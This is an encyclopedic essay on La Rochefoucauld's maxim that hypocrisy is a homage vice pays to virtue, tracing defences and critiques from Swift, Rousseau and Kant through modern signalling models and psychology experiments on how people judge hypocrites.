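# Defences of hypocrisy as the tribute vice pays to virtue

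## The maxim and the vice it describes

Hypocrisy is claiming, by word or by show, a virtue or commitment that one does not have or does not act on. Moralists and preachers have condemned it since antiquity. A smaller group of writers defends it, at least in part, and they often quote the French nobleman François de La Rochefoucauld (1613–1680), who wrote that hypocrisy is a homage that vice pays to virtue. They read the sentence more broadly than he meant it, taking it to mean that a hypocrite does less damage than an open wrongdoer, because by pretending he admits that the standard he breaks has authority over him. The argument began in religion and morals and later moved into political theory, where Judith Shklar and David Runciman have treated it at length.

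### The maxim in its book

La Rochefoucauld came late to moral writing. As a young man he plotted against Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Louis XIII, and then fought on the losing side of the Fronde, the civil war in which the French nobility tried to win back its power from the court. J. W. Willis Bund and J. Hain Friswell, who translated him into English in 1871, relate that a head wound in the fighting at Paris blinded him for a time, and that the war was over before he recovered. He turned to society and the salon of the marquise de Sablé, a Paris hostess whose friends wrote short moral sentences as a pastime. From 1659 he sent her drafts of his maxims, and she collected her friends' written opinions of them. Bund and Friswell follow the critic Sainte-Beuve in tracing the book's bitterness to the treachery La Rochefoucauld had seen at court.

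The result was the *Réflexions ou sentences et maximes morales*, usually called the *Maximes*. L. Aimé-Martin, who edited the text in 1822, counted 317 maxims in the first edition of 1665 and 504 in the fifth, of 1678, the last that the author revised. Number 218 in the edition of 1678 is the one that La Rochefoucauld, in *Réflexions ou sentences et maximes morales*, gave to the defenders of hypocrisy:

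> L'hypocrisie est un hommage que le vice rend à la vertu.

The maxim's date is less certain than its wording. WIST (2023), an online collection of quotations, gives "1665-1678", the span of the five editions. The maxim does not appear among the first 278 of the 1665 edition. In the 1678 edition it stands between remarks on intrepidity and on soldiers who risk just enough to save their honour, but in 1665 those two remarks are separated by sayings on conspiracies and on victory. La Rochefoucauld therefore probably added it in a later edition.

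English translators have rendered *hommage* as both "homage" and "tribute". Of the versions that WIST lists, George Stanhope's of 1694 has "a Sort of Homage", and most of the others before the twentieth century also have "homage". Heard's translation of 1917 is the first in the list to use "tribute", and Constantine FitzGibbon's of 1957, "Hypocrisy is the tribute that vice pays to virtue", is close to the form that English speakers now quote. Homage was the ceremony in which a vassal acknowledged his lord, while tribute is a payment that enriches whoever receives it. An English reader may therefore think that virtue gains something from hypocrisy, which the French does not imply.

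### Virtue and self-love

The epigraph of the last two editions is "Nos vertus ne sont le plus souvent que des vices déguisés" ("Our virtues are, most often, only vices in disguise"). According to Aimé-Martin, it first appeared there in 1675 and derives from a harsher sentence in the first edition of 1665. In that sentence, La Rochefoucauld wrote that what the world calls virtue is ordinarily a phantom that our passions create, and that we give it an honest name so that we can do as we like with impunity.

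La Rochefoucauld thought that *amour-propre*, or self-love, lay behind the other passions. In 1665 he defined it as the love of oneself and of all things for one's own sake. He cut the long passage containing that definition after the first edition but kept the idea. He thought that princes often show mercy as a policy to win their peoples' affection (maxim 15), and that what passes for generosity is mostly the vanity of giving, which we love more than the thing we give (263). He also wrote that interest speaks every language and plays every part, even that of the disinterested man (39).

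La Rochefoucauld does not deny that virtue exists. He uses the qualifiers "often" and "most often" throughout the book, and he added some of them in revision. The 1665 text calls fidelity an invention of self-love without qualification, while the 1678 text says this only of the fidelity that appears in most men. He needed the exceptions because hypocrisy can succeed only where people value real virtue. He also wrote that we do not despise everyone who has vices, but we do despise everyone who has no virtue at all (186), and that the world rewards the appearance of merit more often than merit itself (166). A vicious man who wants esteem therefore has good reason to feign virtue. Read beside these maxims, maxim 218 is an observation about what self-love leads people to do for a reputation.

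La Rochefoucauld's own account of his purpose supports this reading. On 6 February 1664, after unfinished copies had circulated, he wrote to Father Thomas Esprit that he had aimed to show that the virtue of the ancient pagan philosophers rested on false foundations. He said that man without faith has only deceptive appearances of virtue, with which he dazzles others and often fools himself, and that the maxims would humble his pride and show him his need of Christianity. La Rochefoucauld was also defending himself, as he was worried about the stir his maxims were causing, and the letter may overstate his piety, but in it he still presents himself as exposing false virtue.

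### From remark to defence

A reader can fairly infer from maxim 218 that the hypocrite lives among people who honour virtue, and that he knows it. This inference is the tribute claim, which holds that a hypocrite acknowledges the authority of the standard he breaks by pretending to meet it. A defence of hypocrisy needs two further premises, which La Rochefoucauld does not state. The first is that the acknowledgement does some good, for instance by helping to keep the standard in force, and the second is that without the pretence the hypocrite would do wrong openly rather than behave well.

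Jonathan Swift admired La Rochefoucauld's *Maximes*, and Bund and Friswell's translation has at its front a couplet in which he vouches for their truth. In *A Project for the Advancement of Religion and the Reformation of Manners* (1709), he urged Queen Anne to favour visibly pious people when she appointed people to office. He foresaw the objection that this would breed hypocrites, and replied that hypocrisy is better than open vice, since the hypocrite wears the livery of religion, admits its authority and takes care not to give scandal. He also thought that a long pretence might tire a man of his vices or even become sincere. Swift always compares the hypocrite with the shameless sinner, and his argument rests mostly on that comparison.

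Later defenders could also find material elsewhere in the *Maximes*. La Rochefoucauld writes that virtue would not go so far if vanity did not keep it company (200), and that the wish to deserve the praise we receive strengthens our virtue (150). He also writes that nothing is as contagious as example, that a bad example frees the malice of our nature, which shame had held prisoner (230), and that men would not live long in society if they were not one another's dupes (87). The preface to the first edition, a letter by a sympathetic writer, comes closer to an outright defence than anything in the maxims. Its writer compares man's corrupt heart to the commander of a besieged town who has run out of money and makes coins of leather and cardboard, which people accept only out of need. But he grants that the imitation virtues these coins stand for have merit and deserve some esteem, because better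 ones are so hard for people to attain.

But other maxims count against the defence. La Rochefoucauld writes that truth does less good in the world than its appearances do harm (64), that we often do good so that we can do evil with impunity (121), and that the name of virtue serves interest as usefully as vices do (187). Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who compared the homage to that of Caesar's murderers kneeling before they struck, was arguably at least as close to the spirit of the book as Swift. The *Maximes* contain material for arguments both for and against hypocrisy, but La Rochefoucauld developed neither.

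### Who counts as a hypocrite

Whether the defence succeeds depends on who counts as a hypocrite. In *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, the philosopher Benjamin Rossi argues that a hypocrite's acts or attitudes conflict with one another, and that the conflict involves something he values or claims to value. Because this is also true of many people who are not hypocrites, Rossi adds that the behaviour must come from pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency or partiality, or from attitudes typical of these vices. He suggests that in all four, the person represents himself as better than he is.

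The pretender is the plainest case. Rossi's example is Uriah Heep in Dickens's *David Copperfield*, the clerk who is "ever so 'umble" while he works to ruin his employer and force the man's daughter to marry him. Heep professes the standards of a loyal subordinate and feigns concern for his employer. La Rochefoucauld described the type two centuries earlier when he wrote that humility is often a feigned submission by which a man means to make others submit (254). Maxim 218 fits this case best because Heep knows what he is counterfeiting.

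A weak-willed believer looks similar to a hypocrite from the outside. Rossi takes the case of Ted Haggard, the American evangelical preacher who condemned homosexual sex from the pulpit while secretly having it, and imagines a version in which the condemnation is sincere. This Haggard lapses once, suffers great guilt, tells his congregation, resigns and stops preaching on the subject. His conduct contradicted his conviction, yet few people would call him a hypocrite.

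Samuel Johnson, the English essayist and lexicographer, drew the same line in *Rambler* 14 (1750), an essay on the gap between how authors write and how they live. He thought it unjust to charge a man with hypocrisy for expressing zeal for virtues he neglects to practise. Such a man may sincerely believe that he ought to conquer his passions without having done so yet, just as someone who believes in the benefits of a voyage but lacks the courage or industry to set out can honestly recommend it to others. Johnson observed that people readily accept this outside morals and religion, where they see men act against their own interest every day without concluding that those men are ignorant of it. He also held that an argument for virtue keeps its force whether or not it has persuaded the person who makes it.

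Under Johnson's distinction, a man who recommends a virtue without claiming to possess it is not a hypocrite. An author who let his readers believe that he lived as he wrote, and enjoyed their esteem for it, would be much closer to Heep. Failing to meet a standard one sincerely holds is therefore not enough for hypocrisy, which also requires a false claim about oneself.

A person can make that claim without mentioning himself, by blaming others for what he does too. Rossi explains that to judge that one man ought not to do something is to judge that anyone in relevantly similar circumstances ought not to do it, so the accuser commits himself to a rule that covers his own conduct. La Rochefoucauld observed that pride has a larger part than kindness in our reproaches, and that we correct people less to improve them than to persuade them that we are free of their faults (37).

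The philosophers Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller identify the hypocritical blamer by an unfair disposition to blame others and not oneself. Rossi responds with another altered version of Haggard, who reproaches himself each time he lapses but soon puts the matter out of his mind to protect his picture of himself as a pious man. He goes on silently condemning others, demanding that they take responsibility for their conduct while taking none for his own. Rossi considers this hypocrisy even though the self-blame is genuine. Hypocrisy can involve little conscious deceit, as in the biblical story of King David. After taking Bathsheba and arranging her husband's death, David is sincerely furious when the prophet Nathan tells him of a rich man who killed a poor man's only lamb. On one reading, David has never examined what he did, and the people around him were unlikely to raise the subject because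 he was king.

The self-deceiver also believes his own false account. Rossi imagines Polly, a new PhD in geology, who tells a friend that working for an oil company would be deeply immoral. The friend mentions a starting salary of 500,000 dollars. A few weeks later Polly has a job at BP and explains that the science is less clear than she had thought. If the salary only prompted her to read more, and she read fairly, she cannot be faulted for changing her mind. If wanting the money biased her reading of the evidence, but she still believes she judged it impartially, she is a hypocrite towards herself. Runciman calls this second-order hypocrisy, meaning hypocrisy about one's own mask.

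La Rochefoucauld's idea of hypocrisy included self-deception. We are so used to disguising ourselves from others, he wrote, that in the end we disguise ourselves from ourselves (119). In his maxim on grief (233), he describes people who think they are mourning a friend but are really mourning the loss of the friend's good opinion or of their own comforts. He calls this a kind of hypocrisy because they deceive themselves. He judged mourners who keep up their tears for the sake of a reputation, long after the sorrow has gone, to be less innocent because they deceive everyone.

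Deceit about one's reasons is not always hypocrisy. Rossi offers a partly fictional version of Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence under Hitler, who turns against the regime because of the massacres of Jews in Poland. To win over officers who would not be moved by those deaths, he pretends that his reason is Hitler's warmongering. He deceives them thoroughly, but he is not a hypocrite, because he does not pretend to be better than he is.

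### Five goods that hypocrisy is said to do

Defenders of hypocrisy have mostly had in mind people who pretend to be virtuous, and sometimes states and institutions that do the same. They credit hypocrisy with five different effects, and an argument or piece of evidence about one may not apply to the others.

1. It signals: a person who takes the trouble to pretend shows onlookers that the standard still commands respect.
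2. It hides bad example: a vice that stays out of sight finds fewer imitators than an open one.
3. It trains: someone who acts a virtue for long enough may pick up the habit, and eventually the virtue.
4. It binds: a person or government that has professed a standard in public gives critics something to quote, and finds it costlier to ignore the standard afterwards.
5. It keeps political peace: citizens who do not insist on proof of one another's sincerity spare themselves a hunt for hypocrites that has no natural end.

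## What a pretence of virtue tells those who see it

The tribute claim treats hypocrisy as evidence, and the argument for it compares the hypocrite with a counterfeiter. Nobody forges a coin that buys nothing, so forged shillings in a town's tills show that the shopkeepers there accept real ones. In the same way, feigned honesty suggests that honesty is worth something to the people who see it. The reasoning has four steps:

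1. Feigning a virtue costs effort, some self-restraint and the risk of exposure.
2. People bear these costs only when they expect a return.
3. The return comes from other people, who treat a person better when they believe he has the virtue.
4. If someone keeps up a pretence, he therefore probably lives among people who value the virtue.

This conclusion is about the audience. It gives no reason to think that the hypocrite himself respects the virtue, since he may fake it only because others respect it.

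A pretence of virtue does not always show that its audience values the virtue, because people can reward the pretence for other reasons. If a government fines people who stay away from church, full pews show what the government wants but little about what the congregation values. Or everyone in a village may privately find a rule pointless but feign respect for it because they believe their neighbours take it seriously. Their pretence then shows only that they have misread one another. The safer inference is that the pretender expects somebody who matters to him to care about the standard. That expectation is still worth knowing, because he is risking his reputation on it.

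The comparison also suggests an objection to hypocrisy. Forged coins pass only because most coins are good, and every forgery discovered makes shopkeepers more suspicious of the rest. The hypocrite likewise depends on trust that sincere people have built up, and he reduces it.

### Rousseau's retort

The best-known attack on the maxim came out of a quarrel about manners. In 1750 the Academy of Dijon gave its prize to an essay in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that the sciences and arts had corrupted morals and that the politeness of his age hid vice. A year later the *Mercure de France*, a Paris magazine, printed an anonymous reply. Readers soon traced it to Stanislas Leszczynski, the former king of Poland, who was by then duke of Lorraine.

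Leszczynski, in *Réponse au discours qui a remporté le prix de l'Académie de Dijon*, asked whether Rousseau would rather see vice in the open, with scandal added to crime. He thought good manners might be only a refined form of self-love, but that society still gained if the vicious man did not dare to show himself as he was and had to pretend to be decent. He cited La Rochefoucauld's maxim with approval and added that hypocrisy at least keeps weak people from following bad examples.

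In *Réponse au roi de Pologne duc de Lorraine*, Rousseau answered that he would prefer to see vice uncovered, because good people would then trust one another again and learn to distrust the wicked, and society would be safer. He would rather have an enemy attack him openly than strike him from behind. He agreed with the maxim that hypocrisy is a homage, but likened it to that of Caesar's assassins, who "prostrated themselves at his feet to cut his throat more surely". He also compared the hypocrite to a thief who puts on the livery of a house to rob it more easily. Nobody would say that this thief was doing homage to the master. Rousseau thought that the hypocrite insults virtue by profaning its emblems, and adds cowardice and deceit to his other vices.

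The retort refutes one reading of the maxim, on which the hypocrite's homage counts slightly in his favour. The assassins' kneeling expressed no respect for Caesar and did him no good. If anything, it made their crime worse, because they used his trust to get within reach of him.

Rousseau's objection does not refute the four steps above. Caesar's assassins knelt because petitioners knelt before him, and the thief stole the livery because the household let people who wore it pass. Each disguise is good evidence of what the people around the wrongdoer honoured or trusted. Rousseau disputes the premise that the acknowledgement does any good, and he points out that the deception harms someone. Weighing the tribute therefore requires knowing how much the pretence harms the people who believe it.

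### A model of pretence and penalty

Game theorists use signalling games to study claims that listeners cannot easily check. In these games, one player knows something about herself and another has to act on what she chooses to reveal. Jeffers and Schaefer (2025), in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, use such a game to try to explain what they call the hypocrisy norm, people's readiness to condemn a mismatch between words and deeds. They propose that the norm makes moral talk more reliable by increasing the penalty for lying about one's commitments.

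In their example, a vegan organisation wants to hire a committed vegan for a comfortable job, but people who enjoy meat want the job too. Each applicant knows whether she is a vegan or an omnivore, but the employer does not. She tells him either that she is a vegan on moral grounds or that she thinks eating meat is acceptable, and he then decides whether to hire her.

An applicant of either type gets 1 if she is hired and 0 if she is not. The employer gets 1 if he hires a vegan and 0 if he hires an omnivore. If he turns the applicant away, he gets *a*, which is between 0 and 1 and measures how well he can do without her. An applicant who misstates her type loses *c*, which represents the censure that hypocrites face.

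If *c* is 0, an omnivore loses nothing by calling herself a vegan and may gain a job, so every applicant claims to be vegan and the employer learns nothing from the claim. This is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which sincere and insincere people send the same signal. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are sincere, as in Jeffers and Schaefer's formal results (an informal passage gives *p* the opposite meaning). An employer who hires gets 1 if the applicant is sincere and 0 otherwise, or *p* on average, so he hires only if *p* is greater than *a*.

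A light penalty does not stop the lying. An omnivore who gets the job by lying ends up with 1 − *c*, which beats the 0 she would get by telling the truth as long as *c* is below 1. When *c* is above 1, the penalty outweighs the value of the job, so omnivores admit that they eat meat and the employer can believe anyone who claims to be a vegan. This is a separating equilibrium, in which sincere and insincere people send different signals. When *c* is exactly 1, the omnivore is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and pooling, separation and mixtures of the two are all possible.

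Suppose six applicants in ten are sincere, so that *p* = 0.6, and let *a* = 0.5. If the employer turns everyone away, he gets 0.5. Under pooling he hires everyone and gets 0.6 on average, which is only slightly better. Under separation he hires the six vegans and turns away the four omnivores, so his average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The omnivores' pretence therefore lowers his average by 0.2.

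Sincere applicants can also lose. If only four applicants in ten are vegans and *a* is still 0.5, an employer who cannot tell them apart hires nobody, so the vegans miss out on jobs he would gladly have given them. With an effective penalty, he would hire all the applicants and average 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This illustrates Rousseau's point about confidence among good people.

Jeffers and Schaefer do not discuss the tribute claim, but their model has a consequence for it. The tribute appears only where people gain by pretending. The employer must want vegans, enough applicants must be genuine for him to risk hiring, and the penalty for pretending must be too light to deter the others. A penalty that deters every pretender also removes the tribute. So a society without hypocrisy about some virtue may be one where nobody cares about that virtue, or one where people care so much that they punish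 faking it severely enough to deter everyone. An increase in hypocrisy may mean that people have come to respect the virtue more, or only that faking it has become easier or less risky. The counterfeit-coin argument is sound as far as it goes, but the amount of hypocrisy is a poor measure of how much people value the virtue.

The penalty also does less than a moralist might hope, because the model takes each applicant's type as given. When *c* rises above 1, the omnivores stop lying but go on eating meat. In their informal account, Jeffers and Schaefer mention that people may instead comply outwardly with a principle they secretly loathe. These people behave better, though they still pretend about their convictions. How many people would reform their conduct and how many would only stop hiding it is an empirical question, and the second group is the greatest problem for a defender of hypocrisy.

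The chance of getting caught matters as much as the severity of the censure. If a hypocrite has a one in ten chance of exposure, she can expect to lose more than she gains only if the censure harms her more than ten times as much as the job benefits her. Politicians run a greater risk of exposure because so many people are watching them. People also differ in how much they mind blame, so the same censure will deter some and not others. Jeffers and Schaefer do not want the penalty raised without limit, because blaming burdens those who do it, and severe blame burdens them more. The efficient penalty would leave some hypocrites undeterred.

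Jeffers and Schaefer also concede that people misuse the norm. Their example is Al Gore, the former American vice-president and climate campaigner, whose critics on the right attack him for living in a large house though they see nothing wrong with large houses. Such accusations may erode trust, and Judith Shklar thought that people exposing one another's hypocrisy does political harm of its own. Jeffers and Schaefer reply that partisan charges can still deter other would-be hypocrites, whatever the accusers' motives. They would discount accusations that serve the accuser and give extra praise to people who expose hypocrisy on their own side.

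*Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans is reduced* reports an experiment in which participants decided how generously to treat partners who had signalled their party affiliation. When partners had to reveal it truthfully, participants gave more to those on their own side. When partners could lie, participants were on the whole as generous to declared opponents as to declared allies. This was largely because participants, especially strong partisans, suspected some declared allies of lying and gave those partners the least.

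A party label is not a virtue, so the parallel is loose, but the result supports the model, in which a signal loses its value when no one polices it. It also suggests that a person who pretends to share a standard and is not believed may do worse than one who openly rejects it, a possibility missing from the tribute claim.

### How audiences judge the hypocrite

Defenders sometimes say that a hypocrite at least professes the right thing. This treats his good words as partly offsetting his bad deeds, which is how people usually weigh good against bad. A shoplifter who speaks up for human rights seems better than one who does not. Jeffers and Schaefer point out that people judge hypocrisy differently. In their example, an employer who condemns racism in society but discriminates when he hires looks worse because of what he says.

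How harshly people judge hypocrites depends surprisingly little on what the hypocrites said and did. When a member of the European Parliament from Fidesz, Hungary's governing party at the time, which campaigned against gay rights, was caught at an all-male orgy, the harshest criticism came from the left, where most people saw nothing wrong with the sex. Jeffers and Schaefer think the signalling model explains both why good words don't make up for bad deeds and why people condemn false claims to virtues they don't prize themselves. If good words did make up for bad deeds, anyone could again get credit through moral talk alone. And if people condemned only false claims to virtues they prized, many false signals would go unpunished.

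In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) used five studies with short scenarios to test whether false signalling explains the dislike of hypocrites. According to *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, an article for general readers from the Association for Psychological Science, the first study had 619 participants. They read about a runner using performance-enhancing drugs, a student cheating on a take-home exam, an employee missing a deadline on a team project, and a member of a hiking club who was unfaithful. In some versions the character participants later rated condemned the misconduct, and in others somebody else did.

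Participants thought better of a character who condemned a kind of misconduct, but only when they had no information about how he behaved. They were apparently using the condemnation as a clue to his conduct. In the second study, condemning misconduct improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that he did not engage in it. This supports the third step of the counterfeit-coin argument, that an audience rewards people it believes to be virtuous. It also explains why a hypocrite would preach, since preaching is a more convincing claim to virtue than a plain denial of vice.

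In the third study, participants thought less of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who did it after denying that he did. In the fourth, they rated "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it themselves, no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The fifth study ruled out the possibility that confession in general earns forgiveness, because participants thought no better of a character who condemned what he did and then admitted to a different, equally serious offence.

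Jordan and colleagues conclude that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of others falsely signals that they behave well themselves. The honest hypocrite contradicts himself as much as an ordinary hypocrite, but he has already admitted it, so he has not misled his audience. The participants judged fictional people in online scenarios, and a reader with no stake in the matter may be more lenient than a deceived friend would be. Still, the contrast between the fourth and fifth studies is hard to explain if people mainly object to inconsistency.

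In *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas describe a rival theory on which people see hypocrisy wherever someone enjoys moral benefits he does not deserve. They focus on private acts of charity that make a person feel better about himself than he should, with no audience to mislead. The findings about honest hypocrites do not decide between the two theories, because a man who admits his lapses neither misleads others nor claims undeserved credit.

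The honest hypocrite is a hypocrite in name only, since he makes no false claim about himself. He is in the position of Samuel Johnson's author, who recommends a virtue he has not managed to practise. Rousseau took the same position when Leszczynski accused him of condemning learning while displaying a good deal of it. He replied that he adored virtue, and that his own heart told him how far such love is from the practice that makes a man virtuous. Such a person acknowledges the authority of the standard as clearly as any hypocrite, without deceiving anyone. This weakens the defence of hypocrisy, because the acknowledgement does not need the pretence.

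The defender can answer that these studies compare the hypocrite with the wrong person. Swift and Leszczynski set him against the shameless sinner, who breaks the rule and sees no need to respect it, whereas the silent transgressor in the experiments says nothing about the rule. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, come closer to the defenders' comparison. In six studies with 3,545 participants, they compared people who said that it is never okay to lie with people who said that it is sometimes okay. Both then told equivalent lies. Participants judged the second group more harshly, even though the first group were hypocrites and the second had described their own conduct accurately. In the first five studies the gap in moral ratings ran from about a third to seven-tenths of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small to fairly large.

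Few of the participants believed that lying is always wrong, so most were punishing others for admitting to a view that they held themselves. Huppert and colleagues' explanation is that participants took an absolute stance as a sign that the speaker cared about honesty and would be honest in future, even after he had lied, and a flexible stance as a sign of more lies to come. The researchers cite Hillary Clinton, who came under attack in the 2016 presidential campaign for admitting that politicians need to say different things to different audiences. In their studies, people expected to be penalised for such candour, and so did American government officials.

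These results are the best experimental support for the tribute claim. Participants cared whether a person upheld the standard in words, and they gave the hypocrite some credit for this that they did not give the candid liar. But it is not obvious that they were right to. Both speakers had told the same lies, so the absolute stance had already failed once to guide the hypocrite's conduct.

The results also complicate the signalling model, in which an omnivore who tells the truth loses only the job. Suppose that admitting the vice also brings a penalty, *d*, as it did for the candid liars. The omnivore now compares 1 − *c* with −*d*, and does better by telling the truth only when *c* is greater than 1 + *d*. If *d* is 0.3, a *c* of 1.2 no longer separates the two types, as it did when *d* was zero. If *d* is greater than *c*, as the experiments suggest for talk about lying, pretence is the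 better policy even for someone who expects exposure and does not get the job. A society that punishes frank admissions more heavily than hypocrisy should expect a good deal of hypocrisy, much of it from people who have no comfortable way to tell the truth.

An admission that does not dispute the standard seems to avoid most of this harm. Audiences were more forgiving of the honest hypocrites in the earlier studies, who admitted that they did wrong, than of the candid liars in these, who denied that lying is always wrong. No single study compared the two, however, and the earlier ones were about offences such as illegal downloading, where opinion may be less divided than on white lies.

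### Hidden vice and bad example

Everyone in the vegan organisation's office has a reason to find out who is sincere. Swift, in his *Project* of 1709, was thinking of people who have no such reason and take their manners from those above them. He thought his scheme would be worthwhile even if it made only one true convert for every nineteen hypocrites. An employer faced with that mixture would be wrong to trust a show of piety nineteen times out of twenty, and under the model he would hire only if *a* were below 0.05. This would not have troubled Swift, since the nineteen would at least hide their vices.

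Leszczynski made the same argument when he wrote of the contagion of bad example. Rousseau thought that such talk of scandal was very convenient for the vicious. If people took it strictly, he wrote, they would have to let themselves be robbed, betrayed and killed without ever punishing anyone, because a criminal broken on the wheel is a very scandalous sight. But Leszczynski was worried that the sight of a man prospering by his crimes may tempt others, and seeing a man suffer for his crimes does not tempt people in that way. Rousseau does show, however, that keeping vice out of sight cannot be an overriding aim, since it would protect criminals from the law.

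The signalling model leaves out bystanders, but it can be extended to include them. With *p* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, separation is worth 0.2 more to the employer than pooling, and it reveals the four applicants in ten who are omnivores. Let *k* be the harm that each open omnivore does to bystanders by example, in the same units. The total harm is 0.4 × *k*, so separation is better overall if *k* is below 0.5, the value of *a*, and pooling is better if *k* is above it. This calculation leaves out the omnivores' own interest in the job. Rousseau in effect assumes that *k* is small, and Swift and Leszczynski that it is large. The size of *k* depends on how strongly people imitate the vices they see.

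The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin found evidence of such an effect in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), a study of xenophobia around the American presidential election of 2016. Shortly before the vote they offered people in strongly Republican states a small payment to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Some chose in private, while others had reason to think that the researchers might learn who they were. About 54 per cent accepted in private and about 34 per cent in the more public condition, so a fair number of people willing to support the organisation did not want anyone to know it. The researchers told another group beforehand that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, and in this group about 47 per cent accepted in private and 46 per cent in public. After Trump's victory the gap also vanished among people who had not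 been given the forecast.

The private figures changed much less than the public ones, which suggests that the news made people more willing to express a view they already held. In a second experiment, people judged someone who had publicly supported such a cause less harshly if he came from a place where the view was popular. Both results fit Swift's fear. While people conceal a vice, each may think he is unusual, and once they learn how many others share it, the shame that held them back weakens.

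The experiment supports Swift only in part, however. An election forecast changed people's behaviour, and nobody in the first experiment saw another person do anything xenophobic. Hiding dissent also protects a standard whether or not it deserves protection. If most people in a town secretly reject a cruel rule, their concealment keeps it in force, and the first person to break it openly helps the others.

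Swift's argument depends on the hypocrite hiding his conduct well, and at home or at work he often fails. Children are the most likely to see both what he preaches and what he does. The psychologists James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published experiments in 1970 in which children won prizes in a game and could give some of them to charity. The children first watched another player preach either generosity or greed and then give or keep his own winnings. What he did affected how much the children gave, while what he said had little effect on their giving but did affect what they said when the researchers asked them to advise another child. A child who had watched someone preach generosity and keep everything was therefore likely to recommend generosity and keep his own winnings.

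On this evidence, people who see through a hypocrite copy both what he says and what he does. They still profess the standard, as a defender of the tribute claim would perhaps predict, but they also adopt the conduct that breaks it. These were brief encounters with small stakes, and they show little about what children learn from parents over many years.

Research on religion covers the longer period, though less rigorously. In *Religious Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2017), the anthropologist Jonathan Lanman and the psychologist Michael Buhrmester asked American adults how far the people who raised them had acted on their religion, for instance by giving up time or living by its rules. Those who remembered more such conduct were more likely to believe in God, even after allowing for how much religious teaching they had received. Parents who only talk about faith may not set a bad example,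 but they seem to pass on less of it than parents who live by it. The study cannot show that the conduct caused the belief, because it relies on memory and believers may recall their parents' conduct more kindly than unbelievers do.

Exposure can also give listeners a reason to stop listening. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* hypothesizes that people charge others with hypocrisy mostly when they feel threatened, for instance by an attempt to control them or an unflattering comparison, and that the charge helps them reject an unwelcome message. A dieter who dislikes a doctor's advice, for example, will be pleased to find the doctor eating cake. If this is right, a preacher's vice does little harm to his message while it stays hidden, but once exposed it is most useful to those who were most reluctant to hear him. Swift's hypocrites would then protect religion only until they were caught,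 and he proposed to put them in the most visible offices in the country, where their vices would probably be harder to hide.

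## Whether acting virtuous makes people virtuous

Jonathan Swift expected his *Project* (in *The Prose Works of Jonathan Swift, D.D.*, vol. 3) to improve some hypocrites. It would require Queen Anne's household servants to attend church every week, receive the sacrament four times a year and at least appear temperate and chaste. Commissioners would travel the kingdom and report on the morals of men in office. Swift expected some hypocrites to tire of the effort and expense of sinning in secret, and others to become sincere, because religion is often like love, which "by much dissembling, at last grows real".

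A rake who gives up vice because it has become inconvenient has not changed in the same way as a lover who comes to mean what he says. The rake may return to vice when nobody is checking. Swift hoped for a more lasting change. He wrote that once virtue led to promotion, doing their duty would be in people's interest and would become part of their nature, so that one wicked prince could not easily undo the reform.

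The literary scholar Leland Peterson notes that commentators have never agreed whether Swift's *Project* is a satire, though most read it as earnest. They disagreed partly over whether Swift would seriously have recommended more hypocrisy. In *Swift's Project Continued*, a letter to the journal *PMLA*, a reader was surprised that nobody in the debate had mentioned La Rochefoucauld's maxim.

### Kant's permissible illusion

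Immanuel Kant gave the best-known philosophical version of the idea that acting virtuous makes people virtuous. In section 14 of his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), on permissible moral illusion, he wrote that the more civilised people are, the more they are actors. They put on affection, modesty, unselfishness and respect for others, but they deceive nobody, because everyone knows the display isn't sincere. Kant approved of this because he thought that people who play these parts for long enough gradually awaken the real virtues in themselves. He compared everyday virtue to small change. Only a child takes it for gold, but a country is better off with small change than with no money at all, and people can eventually exchange it for gold, though at a considerable loss.

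In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant called courtesy, hospitality and gentleness in disagreement mere tokens. But he also held that a person who shows them obliges others to do the same, and so helps to make virtue widely loved.

Kant observed in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781; A747–8/B775–6) that people tend to hide their real dispositions and display others that pass for good. Since nobody could see through his neighbours' masks, everyone took them for genuine examples of goodness and tried to live up to them. On this account, pretence improves the people who believe it, including pretenders who believe the pretences of others. Kant was writing about masks that deceive, unlike a guest's signing himself "your humble servant", which misleads nobody and so is hardly hypocrisy.

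Kant thought that pretence was useful only provisionally, to bring people out of their crudeness and accustom them to behaving as good people do. Once sound principles have become part of how they think, he argued, they must fight pretence vigorously, because it corrupts the heart and stops good dispositions from growing. In the *Anthropology*, he says that we should value even a show of goodness in others but be merciless towards any illusion of goodness in ourselves, because we use it, out of self-love, to hide our faults.

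Kant defends hypocrisy as a stage of moral education. He gives no test for when that stage ends, and a society always contains both children and adults with settled principles. Anyone who cites him to defend a politician's hypocrisy would have to explain why an adult still needs this stage of education.

### How a part might change the actor

Kant did not explain how pretending to be virtuous makes people virtuous. Psychologists have since proposed several mechanisms, each of which works only under certain conditions.

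Daryl Bem, an American psychologist, argued in the late 1960s and early 1970s that people often learn their own attitudes the way they learn other people's, by looking at what they do. He called this self-perception. Suppose a man starts going to church for appearance's sake. He notices that he goes every week, looks for a reason, finds no obvious pressure on him, and concludes that he must be fairly religious. He then behaves as a fairly religious man would.

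The man must not have an obvious outside reason for going to church. This is a problem for Swift, whose courtiers would know they were there because they would lose their posts if they stayed at home. Rewards may even weaken a motive that was already there. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children, all of whom liked drawing, a certificate for doing it. Later, when they could choose what to play with, these children drew about half as much as those who had been promised nothing. If piety works the same way, a government that rewards it might persuade sincere believers that they attend for the reward.

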